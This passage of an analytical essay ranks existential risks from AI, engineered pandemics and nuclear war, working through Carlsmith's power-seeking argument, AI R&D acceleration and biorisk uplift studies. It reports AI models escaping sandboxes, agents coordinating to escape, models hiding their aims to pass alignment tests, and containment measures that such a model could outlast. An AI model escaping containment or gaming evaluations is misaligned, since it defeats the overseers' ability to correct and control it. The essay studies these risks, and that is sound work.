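Some answers are also hard to reconcile. The biorisk specialists' median forecast was that no state or other group would carry out a biological attack killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The forecasts are compatible if the danger comes late in the century or from a laboratory accident. Williams suggests that the specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimate with the individual routes.

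Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, accepts much of this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that nobody knows how to forecast very unlikely events well, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He still thinks it is important to record and compare them. Without a written figure, two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000.

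No other method is obviously better than surveying opinion. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of such disasters and rated ten methods for producing them. They gave plain opinion surveys a medium score for rigour and a low one for handling uncertainty. Models built from data can do worse. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion.

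Beard and colleagues still support producing numbers, since choosing between risks requires some. They recommend structured methods in which experts give reasons, see one another's arguments and revise their estimates. The tournament did much of this two years later, but the two sides still disagreed. That result is disappointing for the proposal, although a structured debate can be useful even if it only identifies what people disagree about.

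Baum replied to Beard and colleagues' review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He points out that the methods they rate as better are also harder to use, and argues that the extra effort is worthwhile only when the estimate could affect a decision. For example, people should take a measure that reduces a risk and has no downsides, whatever the size of the risk. He adds that officials often care less about the final figure than about the analysis behind it. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accept the trade-off but think that researchers could easily make their methods both more rigorous and easier to use.

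By Baum's test, numbers are worth having when a funder divides a fixed budget among the five threats, but they don't all need to be accurate. In the tournament, people who gave a high figure for one threat tended to give high figures for the others too, so some of the differences between people reflect general pessimism. Comparing each person's estimates only with one another largely removes that effect. The 2026 panel's 67% and 30% are comparisons of this kind, and they are probably a better guide to AI's rank than the underlying 10% and 2%.

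## Does AI belong in first place?

Ord ranks AI first, as did the tournament's forecasters for extinction risk. But a single figure doesn't show how an AI catastrophe would happen. Researchers mostly discuss three routes. AI systems could pursue goals of their own and escape human control, a small group could use AI to seize lasting power, or people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over more of the work of running the world. Each route requires several things to go wrong, and AI's rank depends on how likely those things are to happen together.

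### Systems that escape human control

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks this route into steps and gives each one a probability. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand what they would gain from having power over people.

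Such a system could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to want power. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and a system usually can't achieve its goal after people switch it off. A system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

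The table lists his six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold. The outer columns show what happens if a reader disagrees with him by 15 percentage points on each of the first five.

| Condition | 15 points lower | Carlsmith, 2021 | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build such systems | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 65% | 80% | 95% |
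| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **1.0%** | **5.1%** | **17%** |

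The product of the middle column is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Two people who differ from Carlsmith by 15 points in opposite directions get totals that differ by a factor of 18, although neither holds an extreme view on any single condition. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

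Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can understate the risk. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier conditions have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding conditions tends to lower the total. Carlsmith checked for this with a version that has only three conditions, and 65% × 35% × 20% again gave about 5%, though he concedes that he was already used to the first answer by then. A catastrophe could also happen without all six conditions, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

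Most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people would regain control after a serious failure. Carlsmith counts a system as safe if it behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, even if it would behave badly in others. Developers can make this easier to achieve by limiting what a system can do and where they use it. But they have to predict those situations correctly, and a system that hides its aims during testing could mislead them.

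*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a later survey of the same argument, separates the claim that a system has the wrong goals from the claim that it seeks power to achieve them, which Carlsmith's version combines. A system could have the wrong goals and never try to gain power, so an example of wrong goals isn't proof of power-seeking.

The world could suffer $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and still be a long way from losing control permanently. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that damage on that scale would end in permanent loss of control, partly because people who had let things get so bad would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

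### Power grabs and gradual loss of influence

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which AI does exactly what it is told by the wrong people. For a small group to take over permanently, four things would have to happen:

1. AI systems become able to replace the soldiers, officials and technicians whose cooperation a ruler now needs.
2. A small group gains command of those systems without effective oversight.
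3. Courts, armed forces, rival companies and other states fail to stop it.
4. The group, or its chosen successors, keeps power indefinitely.

If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total risk would be about 6%. At 30% each, it would be below 1%. Research on making AI obedient doesn't block this route, since an obedient system would also obey a tyrant. Capability is already somewhat concentrated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell, and run them with far more computing power than the public can.

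The last step is the most doubtful. Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the support of their own forces. AI could make a ruler much less dependent on human supporters, but foreign rivals would probably have AI too. A regime that lasted fifty years would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower route that doesn't require a plot, a hostile machine or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. Institutions that once needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers then have less reason to serve them. If people can't reverse this, and the resulting world is permanently bad for them, they have lost their future, even if no single event caused the loss.

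The main dispute is whether people would let this continue, since they would have years to notice it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that preventing it would take international coordination, broad regulation and major changes to society, while ordinary incentives favor letting it continue. A company that kept its human staff could lose business to one that didn't, even if the managers of both disliked the result.

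*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. The criticism is fair for accounts in which society's main systems also decay. AI depends on chip factories, power grids and financial markets, so a severe enough decline could halt its progress before people had lost all their influence. The criticism is weaker for accounts in which the economy keeps growing but stops serving people.

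### How far has capability already come?

Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that in 2070 developers would still be unable to build the systems he described. That now looks much too high, given what AI agents can already do. AI is also speeding up AI development.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

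The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

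A doubling of overall progress may also require far more than a doubling of researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the speed at which methods improve takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

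Several forecasters responded by expecting advanced AI sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters expect AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They would count AI as having done so if a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones.

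It is less clear that AI would then improve itself faster and faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large acceleration, but such a shortage could still become serious later.

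Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while military strategy and political persuasion are very open-ended. AI could therefore become excellent at mathematics and programming some time before it could outmanoeuvre governments.

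Even if a reader now treats Carlsmith's first two conditions as certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%, almost exactly Ord's 1 in 10. Faster progress could push the total above 10% only by raising those later probabilities, which it might do by leaving people less time to learn from early failures. If the chance that a serious failure becomes permanent rose from 40% to 60%, the total would be about 15%.

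### What does misbehaviour show?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about early signs that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, also mentioned disclosures about AI agents that coordinated to escape their sandboxes.

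Carlsmith wrote when such behaviour was mostly hypothetical. An escape shows that a system can get past limits its developers thought would hold, but not why it did so. A system that was too persistent at an assigned task might break the same rules as one that was seeking power, and the two would need different remedies.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that these incidents had an 80% chance of occurring if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and a 40% chance otherwise. The Bayes factor would be 2, which would raise Carlsmith's probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 57%. If the first two conditions are treated as certain, the total would rise from 9.9% to 14%. For someone who thinks careless engineering would produce such incidents in either case, the factor would be closer to 1 and the estimate would barely change.

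There is also evidence that the AI systems of mid-2026 were not yet an existential danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already had. The long-run estimates depend mainly on the models that such acceleration would produce, not on those of mid-2026.

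Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but good results are harder to interpret for more capable systems. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. The safe model is then about three times as likely to pass, so a pass is some evidence of safety. But if the dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well until it is over, it might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would then be almost no evidence of safety. Failures are easier to interpret, because a model has little to gain from appearing worse behaved than it is.

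### Will people act on the warnings?

Carlsmith expects people to see a good number of smaller failures before a very large one. Each could lead companies to recall products, governments to pass laws and states to reach agreements. There are precedents. Nuclear accidents helped turn some countries away from nuclear power, and societies have avoided human cloning even though some people had reasons to pursue it. He thinks such corrections could be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

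OpenAI's conduct since August partly fits that expectation. The company paused training and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases for AI an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

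By November OpenAI had also changed how it trains its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training without an internet connection, automatic shutdown if a model gets online, and a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also tests models' alignment and monitors their behaviour when its staff use them. These measures make several kinds of accident less likely. They would protect less against an AI that behaved well until it had wide access and a good chance of success.

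Competition is the larger difficulty. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The launch didn't break a promise, because pausing training doesn't rule out releasing a finished model. But it shows how strong commercial pressure is, even at a company that has just had a serious scare. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach.

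Careful methods can also make a system slower, more expensive or less capable. Without rules that bind everyone, a cautious developer may lose ground to a reckless one. Correcting mistakes also takes time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is even roughly right, there might be only one or two further serious warnings to learn from, though many people reject such short timelines.

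### The case against ranking AI first

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so anyone who fears something worse from either can point to past events. No AI system has ever taken control of a country, so the case for putting AI first has to rest on an argument. RAND's team found little data or rigorous modelling to support or refute that argument, and a plausible story with six steps can be wrong at any of them.

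Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort. The scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He also points out a weakness in the popular analogy that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

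Sceptics also expect society to change more slowly than the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues now add that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. On this view, people would have time to see problems develop, strengthen their institutions and build defences that don't depend on every model being safe. If warning events also prompt action, as they did at OpenAI, each of the later conditions becomes less likely.

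This is a strong case for doubting any precise estimate, but a weaker case for a low one. If sufficiently capable systems are only now arriving, both sides would expect no catastrophe so far, so the absence of one has a Bayes factor close to 1. It will become better evidence if such systems operate widely for years without trying to gain power. Because the theory is thin, the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated. In the earlier shrinkage example, AI still had a higher mean risk than nuclear war after a severe correction for weak evidence.

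The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly is strongest against a gradual loss of human influence, which would require AI to spread through the whole economy. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready, and which are where METR found the acceleration. A few companies could develop very capable systems while hospitals and courts were still adopting older ones. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit what those systems could directly control, but it might also leave governments less able to understand or oversee them.

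Kapoor and colleagues take the danger seriously. They plan regular tests of the automation of AI research and want a wide range of defences, not just alignment. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. Their position gives us good reason to lower our estimate of the probability that a serious failure would become permanent. It gives us less reason to put that probability near zero, since the defences they recommend mostly still need to be built.

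AI should therefore stay first for existential risk, though with less certainty than the threefold gap between Ord's top two estimates suggests. The 2026 evidence is strong on capability but much weaker on whether capable systems would seek power and keep it.

### What would take AI out of first place?

AI would fall to second if its risk dropped below 1 in 30, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. The table starts from the 9.9% risk that Carlsmith's chain of conditions gives when the first two are certain. It shows how far the probability of one condition would have to fall to put AI second if the others stayed the same. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's estimates run only to 2070 and Ord's run to 2120.

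| Finding | Probability it would lower | Would have to fall to about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls, and several more generations of AI still fail at open-ended research and strategy | Developers can build such systems | 34%, from 100% |
| Developers find tests that reliably expose hidden goals, and routinely build capable systems that pass | Safe systems are much harder to build | 13%, from 40% |
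| Highly capable agents work throughout the economy for years without serious attempts to gain power | Systems seek power and do great damage | 22%, from 65% |
| People contain several serious failures, and binding rules then cover every leading developer | The damage grows until humanity loses power | 13%, from 40% |

None of these changes is likely to be large enough on its own, but smaller ones would be enough together. If researchers halved the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and better oversight halved the chance that a failure becomes permanent, the total would fall to 2.5%.

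Power grabs and a gradual loss of human influence would still count towards AI's total. Engineered pandemics would move ahead only if these two risks together added less than about 0.9 percentage points. Concluding that they add so little would require separate findings that no small group could command the most capable systems without outside checks, and that people keep real influence over companies and governments that no longer need their labour.

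## Do engineered pandemics belong in second place?

Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics well below that from AI but 33 times as high as that from nuclear war. Most knowledge of deadly outbreaks comes from natural ones, with few confirmed laboratory accidents and even fewer attacks to learn from.

### Natural outbreaks

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans between 1347 and 1351. Estimates of its worldwide toll are rough, but some exceed a tenth of humanity, which would make it a global catastrophe. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas helped to kill most of the people living there, though over more than a century. The 1918 influenza killed less than a tenth of humanity, and Covid-19 killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3%.

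None of these came close to causing extinction. Many people survived even in the worst-hit regions, and Europe's population recovered from the Black Death within about two centuries.

The tournament's teams used this history to estimate how often a natural disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports that they most often put the rate at 0.3–0.35% per year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters went lower than this because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people who had never been exposed to the disease, and that in a connected world only a new human disease could reach a large population with no prior exposure. But travel also spreads infections faster, and populations are ageing. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent.

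### Accidents and attacks

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak didn't spread further because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, which is why many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

The largest uncertainty is whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Ord wrote in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split. If it did, an accident has already killed tens of millions of people. The tournament counted uncertain cases as fractions, so a pathogen with a 30% chance of having escaped from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an event. On an even split, Covid-19 would count as half an event, and half its death toll would exceed that of every confirmed accident combined. Robert Kadlec thinks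 governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories as a security problem as well as a medical one, according to a summary of his work by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The record of attacks is even shorter. Williams reports that most forecasters counted no past attack, by a state or anyone else, that had killed 100,000 people with a disease. For attacks by states that killed at least 1,000, they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War. (According to one story, a Mongol army started the Black Death in Europe by throwing infected corpses into the city of Caffa, but historians doubt that this made much difference.)

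Many forecasters thought the record was short because an attacker can't aim a contagious disease or keep it away from his own side, and bombs are simpler. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue in a 2025 paper (summarised by CGSR) that advances in biotechnology don't automatically lead states to start new weapons programmes. This is reasonable, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, so poor military value doesn't guarantee restraint. Military value would matter even less to a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately. Ord worries that, although very few people want to do this, the chance that one of them has the means rises as the necessary skills spread.

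### What engineering could change

Natural diseases are rarely both very deadly and very contagious. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people, while measles spreads very easily but kills few of those it infects. Killing people quickly often stops a pathogen from spreading, so evolution tends not to produce both traits together. Someone designing a weapon could try to combine them, or to evade the immunity people already have.

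Killing everyone would still be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the tournament's threshold, it would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million. Some people live in places that outsiders seldom visit. Others would resist the infection because immune systems differ. People who saw the disease coming would also isolate themselves, close borders and look for treatments.

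Australia's attempt to control rabbits shows how these limits can work. In 1950 the government released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon became common because rabbits infected with them lived longer and spread them further. Surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance, and the population partly recovered. However, a fungus has driven dozens of amphibian species extinct, though most of them lived in small areas, whereas humans live almost everywhere. Some scientists also fear that no immune system could recognise mirror bacteria. If so, one of the main protections against extinction would be gone.

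### Does AI help people cause outbreaks?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

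That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because written test results may be weak evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. The participants spent eight weeks on practical tasks similar to those involved in making a virus.

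Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The result is compatible with no benefit, but a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

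Forecasters had expected the AI group to do better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Their median forecast for the AI group was 27%, and the virologists' was 40%. After learning the true figure, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters thought the risk should only about double if AI raised success fivefold in a future trial, which suggests that they saw novices' laboratory skills as one obstacle among several.

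AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

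A reanalysis of the laboratory trial partly reconciles the two findings. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached it, only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. The others often failed because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) went on to succeed in the laboratory. The original coding had counted 56 workable plans, which would have made practical skill look like a much bigger obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect.

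Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training could gain more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this on the one task where they could check, but nearly all their participants were beginners. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard anyway, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

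### What the AI companies report

AI companies test their own models before releasing them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher level, but doubts that tests like these would show in advance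 which model will reach it.

The company making these judgements also profits from releasing the models, and its safeguards have failed before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from those chats for 11 months.

There is some evidence of attempted misuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists asked for help with research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked all five. One group had ties to a military research institute and wanted to make a virus spread more easily or cause more harm. When Claude refused, the group took its request to another company's model. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, warned Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether a state weapons programme was involved, because the same research can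 serve defence or medicine.

Anthropic's distinction between known and new weapons matters for the ranking because existing vaccines, immunity and medical experience would limit an outbreak of a known disease, though it could still kill millions of people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths grew into a global catastrophe. If the annual risk of such an epidemic were 0.3%, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.6% per century. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 3%. But if AI mainly helped people copy known diseases, fewer than one in 50 of the extra epidemics would grow that large. The evidence so far should therefore raise estimates of the risk of serious outbreaks more than estimates of the risk of extinction.

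### Defences since Covid-19

Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected to wait at least two. This was the most encouraging lesson of the pandemic, because a disease that spreads so easily can't be stopped by changes in behaviour alone. But Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months, so even a vaccine developed in a year could arrive too late against a much deadlier disease.

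The political response was less encouraging. Ord thinks people united against the virus for only a few months before old divisions returned. Many people in biosecurity had expected governments to overspend on preparation at first and then lose interest, but spending in Britain and the United States was weak from the start.

Metagenomic sequencing and cleaner indoor air could help before a vaccine exists. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and compares it with known organisms. It could reveal a new pathogen from its rapid growth, possibly before anyone had symptoms. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow airborne infections. Ord was surprised that Covid-19 spread so rarely on planes, and he credits their filtered air. Both approaches work against unfamiliar diseases and require little from the public, and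 research on them doesn't help attackers. They would protect people only if governments and building owners installed the technology widely.

Safeguards can also make an attack harder to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large epidemic rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

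Existing safeguards are weaker than the imagined ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' protections. A careful company also can't stop people from using another company's model. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out to readers of Anthropic's report that no US policy requires developers to test their models for such dangers.

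### Are the extinction estimates inflated?

Published estimates differ by a factor of more than 300. Besides Ord's 3.3%, Williams lists several others, including 2.05% from a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 0.01% from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance of the world's population falling by more than 95%, which could still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. These estimates cover slightly different outcomes and periods, but that can't explain such a wide range.

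In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, Fodor argues that Ord neglects several critical considerations and so "dramatically overestimates" the risks from pandemics and AI. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, and objects that those who publish high estimates offer too little evidence for them.

One reply is that detailed evidence would be dangerous to publish. The tournament's organisers kept extinction by disease out of the debate for this reason. The concern is legitimate, but people can't be expected to accept a high estimate because of evidence they aren't allowed to see. The tournament's seven biorisk specialists, who presumably knew more than most people, gave a median estimate of 1%, less than a third of Ord's figure.

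Another reply is that the lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence here, because hardly anyone has been able to engineer such a pathogen. But that doesn't show that the risk is high.

The dispute is clearer if we separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it would end humanity's potential if it happened. The first two rows below use 2% for the second chance, as Ord does for full-scale nuclear war.

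| Chance that an engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | Share that would end humanity's potential | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (tournament superforecasters) | 2% | 0.016% |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | 2% | 0.06% |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 33% | 3.3% |

Ord's estimate of existential risk is slightly higher than the specialists' estimate for any catastrophe at all. Accepting it requires thinking that catastrophes are considerably more likely than the specialists did, or that almost every one would be permanent. Survivors of a pandemic would still have farmland, machines and libraries, which is a reason to expect a better recovery than after a nuclear war. But an engineered disease might reach places that fallout and famine would spare.

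### Second on which measure?

Forecasters in the tournament thought engineered pathogens were less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe, but the gap was small enough that later evidence could change the order. If AI increased the odds of an engineered catastrophe fivefold, roughly the rise that the institute's experts expected for large epidemics, the superforecasters' estimate would go from 0.8% to 3.9%, about the same as their 4% for nuclear weapons. The specialists' estimate would go from 3% to 13%, well above the nuclear specialists' 8% for nuclear weapons. A fivefold increase is probably too large, because some forecasters had already allowed for progress in AI and the laboratory trial lowered expectations. Still, second or third place is reasonable on this measure, and the risk of natural pandemics adds to the case for preparing.

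If the specialists' 3% estimate for an engineered-pandemic catastrophe is right, engineered pandemics pose a greater existential risk than nuclear war, which Ord puts at 0.1%, as long as more than one in 30 such catastrophes would be permanent. With the superforecasters' 0.8%, the share would have to exceed one in eight. A modest lead over nuclear war is therefore defensible, but not a 33-fold one. An AI system that could replace the experts needed to design new pathogens would strengthen the case for ranking engineered pandemics second far more than another model that helps beginners copy existing ones.

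## Where do nuclear war and great-power war belong?

Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance this century, more than the 3% that the tournament's biorisk specialists gave a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. Nuclear war still ranks lower for existential risk, because he thinks such a war would have only a one-in-fifty chance of ending humanity's potential. Its rank depends on how likely a war is and how many people would survive it. Great-power war is harder to rank because it partly overlaps with nuclear war.

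### Two overlapping threats

Great powers could fight a long war without using nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could break out between smaller powers, such as India and Pakistan, or begin when an officer mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A war over Taiwan in which China and the United States used nuclear weapons would be both a great-power war and a nuclear war.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much nuclear war and great-power war overlap. The researchers asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and where such a war might start. The experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO (which they thought the most likely), China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel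 and Iran. If all five were equally dangerous, the first two, which are between great powers, would account for two-fifths of the risk. The true share from great-power wars is probably somewhat higher, since a war in Korea could draw in China and the United States.

Part of the nuclear risk also comes from mistakes. The median expert thought the risk would fall by 20% if every nuclear-armed state reviewed its safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use, which suggests that experts attribute at least a fifth of the danger to such use. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A false alarm would be most dangerous during a crisis, when an attack seemed plausible, so better relations between great powers would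 also reduce the risk of accidents.

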